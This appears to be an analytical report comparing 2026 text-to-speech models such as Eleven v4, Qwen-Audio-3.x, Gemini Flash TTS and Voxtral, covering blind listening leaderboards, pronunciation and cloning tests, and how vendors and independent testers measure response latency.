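Alibaba's paper contains little evidence from human listeners on expressiveness. Listeners compared the model with an unnamed predecessor and preferred the new model's handling of instructions in 44.8% of cases, against 30.9% for the old one. For naturalness, they preferred the new model in 55.6% of cases and the old one in 42.9%. These are moderate improvements over Alibaba's earlier work, and the paper includes no similar test against an ElevenLabs model.

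### Control, notation and long texts

For many businesses, the more practical advantage over the downloadable Qwen3-TTS models is control over cloned voices. A developer can ask a cloned voice to speak "slowly and clearly", or use the 86 tags Alibaba added, such as "[angry]" and "[giggles]", at the points in the script where they apply. Alibaba Cloud also lists support on certain models and voices for SSML, the older markup language that Eleven v4 doesn't accept. A company with many SSML scripts might be able to move to Alibaba without rewriting all of them.

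The model reads numbers, codes and formulas only a little better than its open relative, Qwen3-TTS, getting 65.7% of the English examples right compared with 60.5%. Accuracy improved most on sums of money and other financial expressions, from 63.0% to 82.8%, and on serial numbers, codes and addresses, from 47.1% to 61.5%. The model still misreads more than a third of serial numbers, codes and addresses, so a telephone agent would need software to spell out booking references first. Alibaba didn't run v3 on this test.

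Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS is also weak on long recordings. It generates at most about three minutes in one pass, compared with about 100 minutes for v4. An audiobook of a little over eight hours would need more than 160 passes, and a producer would have to check the joins. On English texts averaging 358 words, the model had an error rate of 5.00%, compared with 4.81% for Qwen3-TTS and 3.20% for VoxCPM2, an open model. It did keep the voice more consistent than either from one part of the recording to the next.

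Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS is strongest in China, Alibaba's home market. It speaks 20 regional varieties of Chinese, and Alibaba asked native speakers to judge 50 sentences in each. They rated the dialect as perfect in two-thirds of cases and found only minor faults in most of the others. Eleven v4 supports far more languages, but Alibaba has put more work into the regional varieties of Chinese. Alibaba also uses the speech models in its own products, including the Qwen assistant and the coding tool Qoder, as 凤凰网科技's *阿里Qwen-Audio-3.0语音模型上线* (2026) reported in August.

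### The September models

Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS, which succeeded 3.0 in September, also comes in Flash and Plus versions. Alibaba promises that a voice will sound more natural when it switches languages, which is also one of ElevenLabs' main claims for v4. Alibaba's new model soon ranked first on a second Artificial Analysis leaderboard, for controlled voices, 华尔街见闻 reported in *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*.

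Alibaba launched a separate model, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Next, for podcasts, audiobooks, games and film. It generates voices, sound effects and background noise together, and it can clone several speakers for one conversation. Eleven v4 can do this too, but unlike v4, TTS-Next accepts timestamps, so a producer can specify when a line or sound should occur. If TTS-Next follows the timestamps accurately, this could save a good deal of editing when narration has to fit a finished video.

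### Google

Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper, faster Flash-Lite TTS on the same day as Alibaba's September models. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* that Flash TTS supports 130 languages and Flash-Lite 101. ElevenLabs lists 91 for v4. Google sells both models to developers through its cloud platform and suggests audiobooks as one use for Flash TTS. It is also adding the technology to its own products, such as the video editor Google Vids.

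Google separates the script from the directions more strictly than ElevenLabs does. Its developer guide, *文字转语音生成 (TTS)*, tells users to put a general style such as "whispered urgently" in a field separate from the text. Only brief events, such as a cough or a pause, go into the script as tags. The model reads everything else in the script aloud. This avoids some of the confusion between voice directions and sound effects that v4's tags can cause. The guide's dialogue format has two speakers, each with a voice and a style for every line. Developers can request audio in telephone network formats, but Google directs those building live, unscripted conversations to a different service.

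To clone a voice, a developer supplies a 30-second sample and a recording in which the speaker consents. Google adds an inaudible watermark to the generated speech and a record of its origin to the file. A provider can enforce such rules only while the model runs on its own machines, so banks and broadcasters worried about impersonation have a reason to prefer a closed service.

Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS took the first two places on a sound-quality benchmark from Hume AI, a voice company. Hume AI's founder, Alan Cowen, is one of the two Google employees who wrote the launch post, so the result calls for some caution. Askable's test, which found a near tie between Flash TTS and v4, is better evidence because neither Google nor ElevenLabs ran it.

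### Inworld, Cartesia and Speechify

The other leading closed models come from companies much smaller than Google or Alibaba. Inworld began by building AI characters for video games, which have to answer players without an awkward wait. Its current speech model, Realtime TTS-2, is for live conversation, so it competes more with v4 Turbo than with the main v4 model.

Cartesia sells its Sonic models mainly to developers of voice agents. Its founders helped develop state-space models, a type of network that keeps a fixed-size summary of everything it has processed so far. Each new step therefore takes the same amount of computation however long the conversation has lasted, whereas a standard language model needs more computation per step as the conversation grows. Sonic 3.5 generates about 120 characters per second, according to Build Fast with AI. People read aloud at roughly 17 characters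 per second, so one request produces speech about seven times as fast as a caller hears it. Cartesia has since released Sonic 3.6.

Speechify is best known for an app that reads articles, documents and books aloud, but it also sells its Simba models to developers through an API. Simba 3.2 was the model statistically tied with Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS in July. It generates about 30 characters per second, nearly twice as fast as Alibaba's model, which generates about 16. Sixteen characters per second is barely the pace of ordinary reading, so a live application using Alibaba's high-quality version would have almost no margin if the service slowed down. A publisher preparing an audiobook overnight could ignore the difference.

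## What blind listening tests show about quality

Artificial Analysis runs the Speech Arena, the blind listening test whose leaderboard had Simba 3.2 and Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS tied. The firm publishes two leaderboards, and at the end of September 2026 ElevenLabs and Alibaba could each claim first place on one. The arena's scores also conflict with the results of Mistral's own listening test of Voxtral TTS, and Qwen3-TTS scores far lower in the arena than Alibaba's measurements would suggest.

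### How votes become scores

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes its listening test as of 1 December. Listeners compare two clips without knowing which systems made them, and must choose one. The texts come from customer service, entertainment, knowledge sharing and assistants, and include difficult material such as codes and strings of digits. Artificial Analysis generates each clip once, reuses it for every vote, and equalizes loudness so that louder clips have no advantage.

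Anyone can vote in the *Speech Arena* on Artificial Analysis' website, and the firm asks voters to listen to each clip for at least three seconds. Someone who votes that early has judged the voice and the recording quality more than how the sentence is read. But most of the votes behind the published scores come from a paid panel. For English, the panelists are native speakers living in the United States or Britain.

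The firm then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a rating R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Artificial Analysis calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It says it uses the standard Elo scale, which divides the gap between two ratings by 400 when converting it to a win probability. On that scale, a model with a 10-point lead is expected to win about 51% of votes, rising to 57% at 50 points, 64% at 100 and 76% at 200. Only the gaps between ratings affect these percentages, so the firm fixes one model's rating on each board at 1,000. In August, Zonos-v0.1, an open-weight model, had that fixed rating on the board for providers' own voices.

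The formula also predicts results for pairs that listeners have rarely compared. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) and A should win about 69% against C. This works as long as quality lies on a single scale. If listeners like C for something that A in particular lacks, A's real share could be lower.

Artificial Analysis weights old and new votes equally, but it gives less weight to votes on pairs of models that are compared very often. New models get extra comparisons so that they soon have a rating. When a company materially updates a model, Artificial Analysis lists the updated version as a new entry with no votes.

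### Two boards for two kinds of customer

On the Provider Voice Arena, Artificial Analysis tests each model with up to eight voices that its maker offers, two for each combination of gender and accent (American or British). It prefers voices that the maker displays prominently, avoids heavily stylised ones, and lets makers request particular voices. If an open model comes without voices, Artificial Analysis clones the voices of professional actors from recordings.

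In a blind test of stock voices, listeners hear roughly what a customer who picks one will hear, but the score depends on the voice as well as the model. A company with a large library of attractive voices can do well even if its model is no better than a rival's.

The Controlled Voice Arena removes that advantage by having every model clone the same recordings. The English recordings come from eight professional speakers. Nine other languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Arabic, have one man and one woman each, and native speakers vote. This leaderboard is more relevant to a publisher with its own narrator. But because the recordings are professional, the results are weak evidence of how well the models clone a voice recorded on a customer's phone.

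Artificial Analysis calculates scores separately for the two leaderboards, each with its own reference model fixed at 1,000, so a score of 1,177 on one isn't necessarily worse than 1,229 on the other.

### First place in 2026

Inworld's TTS 1 Max ranked first on 7 November 2025, according to Modular (2025), whose platform ran it. Magic Hour's *Text to Speech Model Leaderboard* (2026) listed its successor, TTS 1.5 Max, first with a score of 1,217 on 7 April 2026. On 4 June the same model, apparently renamed Realtime TTS 1.5 Max, still led Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* with 1,208, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS with 1,204 and Eleven v3 with 1,176.

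The lead then changed more often. On 22 June, Artificial Analysis ranked Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-TTS first with 1,224, two points above Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus reached 1,237 on 20 July, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布语音合成大模型Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS，登顶Artificial Analysis榜首* (2026). By 2 August its score had fallen to 1,227, and Simba 3.2 led with 1,229. Some time after 25 August, before Eleven v4 arrived, Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 was first, according to Pinggy's *best open source self hosted text to speech models*, a company blog post.

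Press reports of these ranks can be out of date when they are published. 新浪网's *阿里语音大模型登顶SpeechArena国内第一，拿下语音交互领域全满贯* (2026) reported on 21 July that Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-TTS-Preview ranked fifth in the world, with a score of 1,190, and was the highest-ranked Chinese model. But Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus, also a Chinese model, had ranked first the day before. The article was probably based on an older copy of the leaderboard.

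A model can fall in rank even when its score barely changes, as Eleven v3 did. Artificial Analysis' *Eleven v3 Quality ELO, Speed & Price Analysis* gave it 1,176 points on 28 April. It had the same score on 4 June and 1,173 on 2 August, but between those last two dates it dropped from third to tenth. Eight of the nine models above it in August had come out since April. Speechify's Simba 3.0 fell further. TechIntelPro's *Speechify SIMBA 3.0 enters global top 10 TTS leaderboard* reported it in seventh place earlier in the year, and by August it was 23rd.

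### When "first" means very little

Simba 3.2 led Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus by two points on 2 August, which corresponds to an expected 50.3% of votes in a direct comparison. Each score had a 95% margin of error of ±16 points. Separating two models that close would take more than 100,000 direct votes between them, but each had only about 1,600 votes in total, against all opponents. It was therefore impossible to tell which model was better, and a difference that small would hardly matter to a customer.

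Artificial Analysis publishes a range of plausible ranks beside each score, which is more useful than the rank itself. Simba's range was first to second, and Qwen-Audio's was first to third. Overlapping margins do not always mean a tie. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS scored 1,212 with a margin of 13, which overlaps with both leaders' margins, but its range began at third, probably because every score is relative to Zonos. An error in Zonos's score shifts all the other scores equally, leaving the gaps between them unchanged, so the firm can estimate a gap more precisely than the separate margins suggest.

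The margins also leave out some of the uncertainty. Collecting more votes on the same clips narrows the margins, but it doesn't show whether eight other voices would have done better, or whether a model that rarely fails just happened to avoid failing in the one clip it generated for each text.

### What is known about v4's first place

v4 led the board for providers' own voices, according to ElevenLabs' Japanese press release of 29 September, *イレブンラボ、「演じる」AI音声モデル「Eleven v4」を提供開始 低遅延版「Eleven v4 Turbo」も同時公開* (2026). Its text gives no score, margin or number of votes, so the lead could have been as thin as Simba's or a clear one.

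The release came out within about a day of the launch, so Artificial Analysis must have collected its votes before v4 was on sale or very soon afterwards. New ratings tend to be less precise because they have fewer votes. In August, a model with 561 votes had a margin of error of 19 points, compared with 11 for Multilingual v2, which had almost 7,500 votes.

ElevenLabs last updated Staniszewski and Dabkowski's launch post on 19 October, when it still described v4 as ranked first. That doesn't show that v4 was leading on that date, let alone in December, because Artificial Analysis recalculates the scores several times a day and five other models had held first place between April and the launch.

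Before v4, ElevenLabs was also closer to the top than v3's tenth place suggests. Another of its models, v3 Conversational, had 1,220 points on the same board on 21 August, according to Artificial Analysis' *v3 Conversational Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis*. At the start of that month, v3 had 47 fewer points, and Simba 3.2 was within a few points of 1,220. For stock voices, v4 may therefore have improved less on ElevenLabs' best earlier result than on v3.

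On v4's launch day, 华尔街见闻 reported that Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS was first on the Controlled Voice Arena, with a rating of 1,177. Alibaba's and ElevenLabs' claims can both be true because they refer to separate leaderboards. Alibaba's result also doesn't show that v4 lost on that board, since v4 might not yet have had a rating for cloned voices. Artificial Analysis may leave a model off a board until it has enough votes.

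v4 also came first in Askable Labs' English test, nearly tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS. Given both results, it is fairly safe to place v4 among the best models of autumn 2026. There is reason to doubt the margins in ElevenLabs' own test, however, because v4's smallest win there was worth about 108 points, while only 40 points separated first place from ninth in the arena in August.

### The open-weight models in August

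Artificial Analysis listed 92 models on the Provider Voice Arena on 2 August, 15 of them with open weights. The last column below gives the formula's result for each model's gap with Eleven v3.

| Model | Rank | Score | 95% margin | Expected share of votes against Eleven v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simba 3.2 | 1 | 1,229 | ±16 | 58% |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | 2 | 1,227 | ±16 | 58% |
| Eleven v3 | 10 | 1,173 | ±12 | – |
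| Fish Audio S2 Pro (open) | 20 | 1,123 | ±14 | 43% |
| Multilingual v2 | 29 | 1,097 | ±11 | 39% |
| Flash v2.5 | 35 | 1,081 | ±11 | 37% |
| Voxtral TTS (open) | 38 | 1,070 | ±14 | 36% |
| Qwen3 TTS Flash | 79 | 933 | ±15 | 20% |
| Qwen3 TTS | 81 | 915 | ±14 | 18% |

Fish Audio S2 Pro was the best open-weight model. It was clearly behind v3, but listeners would still have preferred it in more than 40% of comparisons between the two. Pinggy reports that another open-weight model, the three-billion-parameter Breeze TTS 2, overtook v3 on the board within weeks, after its maker published the weights on 25 August. The model's licence allows only research and non-commercial use.

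Voxtral TTS, which has four billion parameters, did about as well as much older and smaller systems. One of these, Kokoro, has 82 million parameters and scored 1,055, and the two models' plausible ranks overlap.

It is uncertain which Qwen3 model listeners heard, because Alibaba has used the name for both open and closed models. Artificial Analysis lists the closed Qwen3 TTS Flash separately. The entry called simply "Qwen3 TTS" is probably the open family that Alibaba released in January, since it has no price and the firm gives none for open-weight models that it doesn't find on a paid API. It is unclear from the entry whether the test used the 0.6B or the 1.7B model, or whether the voices were presets or clones of actors. Only two of Alibaba's nine presets belong to native English speakers. If Artificial Analysis used any of the other seven to fill its eight places, their accents may have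 lost the model votes.

Even so, 81st out of 92 is a poor result for a model with the lowest English error rate in Alibaba's comparison. Alibaba also measured better speaker similarity for it than for Multilingual v2 in all ten languages, yet the arena's scores imply that listeners would choose Multilingual v2 about 74% of the time. Neither measure captures whether a reading is pleasant, so the votes are the better guide for a company choosing a stock English voice.

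### Why Mistral's listeners disagreed

Based on the arena's scores, Voxtral TTS should win about 36% of votes against Eleven v3, but it won more than half in both versions of Mistral's test. The other two rivals in Mistral's test were also on the arena's leaderboard in August.

| Rival | Voxtral's expected share in the arena | Mistral, emotion only in the text | Mistral, emotion requested |
|---|---|---|---|
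| Flash v2.5 | 48% | 58.3% | Not tested |
| Eleven v3 | 36% | 55.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 55% | 37.1% | 35.4% |

Chance alone doesn't explain the v3 result. If the arena's two margins are independent, the 103-point gap could be off by about 18 points, which puts Voxtral's expected share between 33% and 38%. Mistral's figures stay above that range even with their wider margins. The treatment of ties doesn't explain the result either. If Mistral had forced a choice, undecided listeners would probably have split about evenly, pulling the results towards 50% rather than 36%.

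Mistral's clear loss to a Google model doesn't fit the suspicion that it designed the test to favour Voxtral, because a company that only wanted to flatter its model would have left that result out. Mistral did choose the prompts, voices and settings, and it had a product to launch, whereas Artificial Analysis says it takes no payment for listings or favourable results. But according to the arena, Voxtral should narrowly beat the Google model it lost to in Mistral's test. The arena's entry is the December 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, and Mistral may have used a different one.

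The emotional prompts probably account for the difference with Gemini. Most of Mistral's lines expressed a particular emotion, while the arena mixes ordinary customer-service replies and explanations with entertainment. Gemini's models are good at acting out a description, as Alibaba's comparison of instruction following showed, and Mistral's prompts gave them more chance to do so. But Eleven v3 is also a model for expressive speech, so the same prompts should have helped it against Voxtral, and they didn't. The arena's digits and codes, which Mistral's listening test didn't focus on, could explain a little of the gap if Voxtral reads them badly.

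Language can't explain the difference in results. One of Mistral's four voices was French, while the arena's Provider board tests American and British voices. If each voice received a quarter of the votes and Voxtral won 36% in English, it would have needed to win 96% in French to reach 51% overall, and more than 100% to reach 55.4%. The listeners were also similar, since both tests used native speakers.

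The remaining explanation, the choice of voices, is the most likely main cause. Mistral's test used only four pairs of voices, so a single weak or unsuitable v3 voice would have affected a quarter of the comparisons. The arena uses up to eight voices per model, and Mistral's four included no American woman. The Controlled Voice Arena, where both models clone the same actors, could settle much of this. If Voxtral came close to v3 there, the choice of voices would explain the gap on the other board.

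The arena deserves more weight for ordinary English speech in a stock voice. Voxtral's score is based on 1,736 votes and v3's on 3,920, in comparisons with many other models. Mistral's test is more relevant to someone who wants one of its four voices to read emotional lines.

### Whether anyone has compared v4 with the open models

The Provider Voice Arena is the only one of these tests that has ranked Eleven v4, Voxtral TTS and Qwen3-TTS on the same scale, although the scores for the two open models date from August. Eleven v4 probably needed at least 1,220 points to come first, the score v3 Conversational had that month. With that score, it would win about 70% of votes against Voxtral and 85% against the Qwen3 entry. These percentages are estimated from scores taken weeks apart, not counted from direct votes, and apply to stock voices in English. Askable Labs instead tested v4 against newer,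 hosted models from Mistral and Alibaba.

Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) appeared on 30 September, two days after v4. It focuses mainly on open-source and multilingual models, and includes voice cloning. It is useful for choosing between Qwen3-TTS and other downloadable models, but less so for judging a closed model such as v4.

Other projects also separate open models from closed ones. tts-bench compares 99 open models on three computers and runs a blind public vote on default and cloned voices. It also tests ElevenLabs and more than 20 other paid services on the same prompts, but puts them on a separate board, "never ranked against the local models". TTS AGI, a community group on Hugging Face, runs a general arena and a smaller one for cloned voices to find the best open model.

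A larger study, VoiceArena's *What 44,000 Human Votes Reveal About Where Text-to-Speech Models Actually Fail* (2026), appeared in June, too early to include v4. It analysed 44,387 votes on nine models in six languages, including English, Hindi and Arabic. The study concludes that listeners often struggle to tell leading systems apart on simple material, and that reliability is now the harder problem. A preference vote is a weak test of reliability, because a listener may choose the warmer voice without noticing that it misread a code.

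Artificial Analysis runs a separate pronunciation test for that reason. Every model reads the same difficult sentences, containing items such as 6'2", "Chapter XVII" and e-mail addresses. Usually at least three reviewers judge whether each marked item is pronounced correctly, and the score is the share of "yes" answers among all "yes" and "no" answers. A business that wants an agent to read out addresses could learn more from this test than from either arena.

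Voice cloning remains the largest gap in the evidence on v4. Clones made with v3 were a weak match for the original speaker, and a good score on the Controlled Voice Arena would not prove that ElevenLabs has fixed this. Artificial Analysis designed the arena to compare naturalness, pronunciation and pacing when every model uses the same voice, and listeners choose the clip they prefer. A model could gain votes by making an actor's voice more pleasant, even if it sounded slightly less like the actor.

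Tests of which voice listeners prefer and tests of which sounds most like a real person can give very different results. On the Provider Voice Arena, the open model Chatterbox scored 1,012, so it should win about 64% of votes against the Qwen3 entry. But when Baroudi and colleagues asked listeners to pick out the real recording, listeners mistook Qwen3-TTS for it at least three times as often as Chatterbox. That test was small and used office meetings, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, someone who wants v4 to reproduce a particular person's voice would need a test like theirs, in which listeners hear the real speaker.

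## Which model answers fastest, and what the figures measure

Listeners in a blind test hear finished clips, so their votes don't reflect how long each model took to start speaking. That delay matters on the telephone, because a caller who hears silence may repeat the question or think the line has dropped. ElevenLabs advertises a delay of about 150 milliseconds for v4 Turbo. Alibaba and Mistral report shorter delays for their open-weight models, 97 milliseconds for the smaller Qwen3-TTS and 70 for Voxtral TTS, but the three companies start and stop timing at different points. In an independent test of hosted services almost three weeks before v4 came out, at least three rivals took less than 150 milliseconds, including network delay and any silence at the start of the audio.

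### The parts of the delay

In a voice agent, a TTS model can't start speaking until a language model has written some of the reply. LiveKit's *Benchmarks* therefore times language models to their first complete sentence as well as their first word, because a full sentence lets the agent begin talking. A TTS model that accepts text as it arrives, such as Qwen3-TTS, can start sooner, but it has to set the intonation before it receives the end of the sentence.

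The text then travels to the TTS provider. *Understanding latency*, an ElevenLabs guide that predates v4, puts the round trip over the public internet at 20 to 200 milliseconds, plus a few milliseconds for the server to check and schedule the request. If the server is busy, the request also waits in a queue. The model then generates the first frames, and a decoder turns them into audio, which may begin with silence. Finally, the caller's audio player may delay playback while it buffers the start of the stream to prevent stuttering. A 500-millisecond buffer is common, according to the guide, and would add a delay more than three times as long as the one advertised for v4 Turbo.

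From the moment the text is ready, the caller therefore waits for

network + queue + first frames + decoding + opening silence + player buffer.

ElevenLabs reports a median inference time of about 100 milliseconds for v4 Turbo, which covers only the model's own work, and a median time to first speech of about 150 milliseconds. The chart in Staniszewski and Dabkowski's launch post has "Latency-with-silence" in its image filename, which suggests that the 150 milliseconds include any silence at the start. That leaves only about 50 milliseconds for everything besides inference, so a customer far from ElevenLabs' servers will probably wait longer. In the same chart, the rivals take between 262 and 814 milliseconds.

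The launch post advertises these speeds for Turbo but none for the full v4 model. This matters more to a developer who wants the full model's voice in a live product than to an audiobook producer.

In the older guide, ElevenLabs called the trade-off between speed and quality permanent. It put the inference time of its Flash models at about 75 milliseconds and wrote that customers could not get v3's quality at that speed. Staniszewski and Dabkowski now present Turbo as both fast and expressive. If Turbo sounds as good as v3, ElevenLabs was too pessimistic in the guide. But v4's first places in the listening tests went to the main model, so they don't show how good Turbo sounds.

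### Qwen3-TTS and Voxtral TTS under load

Alibaba advertises a latency of 97 milliseconds for Qwen3-TTS, which is the time the 0.6B model takes to produce its first packet of audio with the 12.5 Hz tokenizer. The language model takes 93 milliseconds to generate the tokens, and the decoder takes 4 to turn them into sound. The 1.7B model takes 101 milliseconds, with 97 for the tokens and 4 for decoding. Each packet holds four 80-millisecond frames, so the caller has 320 milliseconds of speech to listen to while the model prepares more. Neither total includes network delay or any silence in the packet.

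*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* appears to mislabel one figure. It lists the 1.7B model's steady pace as 21 milliseconds of language-model time per packet, plus 4 for decoding. Each packet holds 320 milliseconds of audio, so the real-time factor (RTF) should be 25 divided by 320, or 0.078. The report instead gives 0.313, which is 25 divided by 80, the length of one frame in milliseconds. The 21 milliseconds are therefore probably the time for one frame. That also fits the first packet, where four frames would take 84 milliseconds and leave 13 for processing the text and starting up.

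With six simultaneous requests, the language model takes 328 milliseconds and the decoder 5, so the caller waits 333. Each frame takes 32 milliseconds to generate, up from 21 for a single request, so four frames account for 128 of the model's 328 milliseconds. The other 200 pass before the model reaches its steady pace, compared with 13 for a single request, probably because the requests arrive together and compete for the processor.

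| Model | Simultaneous requests | Time to first audio | RTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS 0.6B, 12.5 Hz | 1 | 97 ms | 0.288 |
| | 3 | 179 ms | 0.338 |
| | 6 | 299 ms | 0.434 |
| Qwen3-TTS 1.7B, 12.5 Hz | 1 | 101 ms | 0.313 |
| | 3 | 195 ms | 0.363 |
| | 6 | 333 ms | 0.463 |
| Voxtral TTS | 1 | 70 ms | 0.103 |
| | 16 | 331 ms | 0.237 |
| | 32 | 552 ms | 0.302 |

A server that handles six requests at once can serve more than six callers. The train sentence lasts about four seconds, and at an RTF of 0.463 the model generates it in 1.9 seconds. The server can work on other calls while the rest of the sentence plays and while the caller talks. The load rises when several agents start a sentence at once.

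An RTF below 1 doesn't guarantee smooth playback either. Alibaba's 25 Hz 1.7B model has an RTF of 0.725 at six requests and takes 523 milliseconds to deliver its first packet, which contains about 190 milliseconds of sound. The next packet needs 85 milliseconds from the language model and 147 from the decoder. The caller hears a gap of about 40 milliseconds near the start if the two run in turn, but no gap if the language model works ahead while the decoder runs. The 12.5 Hz models avoid the gap because their small decoder barely slows down under load.

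Mistral tested Voxtral TTS on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor, with 500-character texts and a ten-second reference recording. With 32 simultaneous requests, the first audio took 552 milliseconds to arrive. The real-time factor (RTF) was 0.302, so each listener's audio then arrived about three times as fast as it played. Liu and colleagues recorded no stalls at any of the three loads.

Much of Voxtral's speed comes from the software around the model. The flow-matching network runs 16 times per frame, and launching each small calculation separately wastes time. Mistral uses CUDA graphs to record the whole sequence once and replay it. With a single request, this cut the delay from 133 to 70 milliseconds and the RTF from 0.258 to 0.103. Developers who skip this step could wait almost twice as long with the same weights and processor. Users of the download also can't repeat Mistral's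 exact test, because they have no encoder for the reference recording.

Voxtral's figures look better than Qwen3-TTS's both for one request and under load, but the models ran on different machines. The "Qwen3-TTS Technical Report" describes its hardware only as "a single typical computational resource". If that was much weaker than the H200 used for Voxtral, the hardware could explain the whole difference.

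### One model, four delays

The published delay for ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 depends heavily on how it is measured. ElevenLabs reports 75 milliseconds, which covers only inference. Coval, a company that tests voice systems, measured a median of 185 milliseconds in September 2026, including the network and opening silence. Gradium, which sells a competing TTS service, measured 277 milliseconds from Paris in March, and 324 when it also counted the time to open a connection. The 249-millisecond difference between the highest and lowest figures is eight times the gap between Voxtral's 70 milliseconds and the larger Qwen3-TTS's 101, so ranking those two models and v4 Turbo by their makers' figures would be meaningless.

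On 3 June 2026, Gradium's delay on Coval's leaderboard jumped from 171.9 to 429.6 milliseconds, although Gradium had changed neither its model nor its servers. Coval and Gradium's *How a benchmark change produced a faster TTS model* (2026) explains that Coval had changed how it measures delay. Coval used to stop the clock when the first piece of audio arrived, even if it was silent, which gave an advantage to models that quickly sent silence. It now adds that silence to the delay.

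Coval marks the start of the sound at the first 10-millisecond stretch whose average loudness exceeds a fixed threshold. It chose this over a speech detector because many TTS models begin with a breath, which callers take as the start of a reply but speech detectors often miss.

Gradium's model used to send a median of 225 milliseconds of silence before any speech, and up to 655 in bad cases. The company trained a new model that starts with audible sound, and the median delay fell to 214 milliseconds. Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 returned its first audio after 151 milliseconds, but that audio began with 134 milliseconds of silence, which nearly doubled the wait. Across the models on the leaderboard, silence made up 28% of the delay. ElevenLabs' guide attributes the delay to the network, the server, the model, the player and the rest of the application, but doesn't list silence as a cause.

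### Independent tests of hosted services

Coval sends about 480 English prompts a day to each model through the providers' live services. It publishes its test software, so rivals can check the results. Deepgram, one of the companies on the leaderboard, uses Coval's platform, so Coval is not entirely independent of the industry. Gradium's *TTS latency benchmark 2026* (2026) recorded the results below, which are from 8 September and cover ten of the 26 models. They give the median delay, the range that contains the middle half of requests, and the delay that one request in 20 exceeds.

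| Model | Median | Middle half | Slowest 5% exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluxions Vui | 51 ms | 27–66 ms | 96 ms |
| Inworld TTS Flash 2 | 75 ms | 70–87 ms | 111 ms |
| Palabra TTS v1 | 103 ms | 98–115 ms | 144 ms |
| Inworld TTS 2 | 170 ms | 152–190 ms | 230 ms |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 185 ms | 174–199 ms | 225 ms |
| Gradium TTS | 214 ms | 213–244 ms | 346 ms |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 269 ms | 245–291 ms | 346 ms |
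| Deepgram Aura-2 | 290 ms | 186–417 ms | 522 ms |
| Eleven v3 Conversational | 320 ms | 294–343 ms | 393 ms |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 440 ms | 380–551 ms | 696 ms |

These results cast doubt on the chart in which v4 Turbo is the fastest model and no rival takes less than 262 milliseconds. In Coval's test, six competitors had models with medians below that: Fluxions, Inworld, Palabra, Gradium and two that the table leaves out, Soniox (255 milliseconds) and Rime (256 milliseconds). Either ElevenLabs left these six out of its chart, or its test conditions made them slower.

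Coval's readings predate v4 Turbo, but they allow a rough estimate of its speed. Flash v2.5's median was 110 milliseconds above the 75 that ElevenLabs gives for inference. Adding the same 110 to Turbo's 100 would give 210 milliseconds, close to Gradium and slower than Flash v2.5. If Turbo instead matched ElevenLabs' own figure of 150 milliseconds, it would still be slower than Vui, Inworld TTS Flash 2 and Palabra. By either estimate, it would be much faster than v3 Conversational, ElevenLabs' previous expressive model for live use.

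Speed rankings change quickly, as listening-test rankings do. In July, CIO Dive's *Palabra's Voice AI Model Ranks #1 for Speed in Independent Industry Benchmark* (2026) announced Palabra's first place on Coval's board, but by 8 September two models were faster. Newer versions aren't always faster, either. Sonic 3.6, which led the Speech Arena in early September, took 171 milliseconds longer to answer than Sonic 3.5 and was one of the slowest models.

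The faster models weren't obviously less accurate. Vui and Inworld TTS Flash 2 both had word error rates of 5.3%, the same as Sonic 3.6. Flash v2.5 had a rate of 6.5% and v3 Conversational had 4.3%, which fits ElevenLabs' description of Flash as a compromise. But these rates fluctuate, and Gradium's own fell from 6.18% to 4.81% in a day.

Artificial Analysis also counts opening silence. If the first audio arrives after 100 milliseconds and begins with 250 milliseconds of silence, it records 350 milliseconds. Its loudness threshold of −40 decibels is numerically the same as Coval's 0.01 (20 × log₁₀(0.01) = −40). The tests differ in other ways. Once a day, Artificial Analysis sends each model an unscored warm-up request and then 12 prompts, from short phrases to passages of up to 700 characters. It publishes the average over seven days, or about 84 requests. A few very slow responses would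 raise that average but hardly move Coval's median.

Artificial Analysis also submits the complete text at once. That is fair to services that need all the text before they start, but it doesn't measure the advantage of a model that can start speaking while a chatbot is still writing. Picovoice, a speech software company, measures that situation more directly, timing from the language model's first token to the first byte of audio. But a model could improve its Picovoice result by sending silence first, because the timing stops at the first byte.

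Some test results agree closely. Vapi's *ElevenLabs Turbo v2.5* reports a median of 265 milliseconds for that older model, from 50 trials in June 2026, and Gradium measured 257 milliseconds in March. Customers can have some confidence in figures like these because the testers worked separately and both included network time.

tts-bench's *local TTS benchmark* also times the first speech from 26 hosted services. The open models that it runs on its own computers have no internet connection to wait for. Two of those computers have Nvidia graphics cards, an RTX 5090 and an older 3090, and the third is a Mac with an M4 chip. The local tests record both cold starts, when the computer still has to load the model, and warm ones. A small business that runs Qwen3-TTS only now and then would find the cold figure more relevant than Alibaba's 101 milliseconds, whereas a call centre would keep the model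 loaded.

### What a caller notices

People leave an average of 208 milliseconds between speakers' turns, according to a study of ten languages that Gradium cites. Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that v4 Turbo can respond faster than the average pause in conversation. Its inference time of 100 milliseconds is shorter than that pause, but a voice agent also needs time to recognise the caller's words, decide that the caller has finished, and write an answer.

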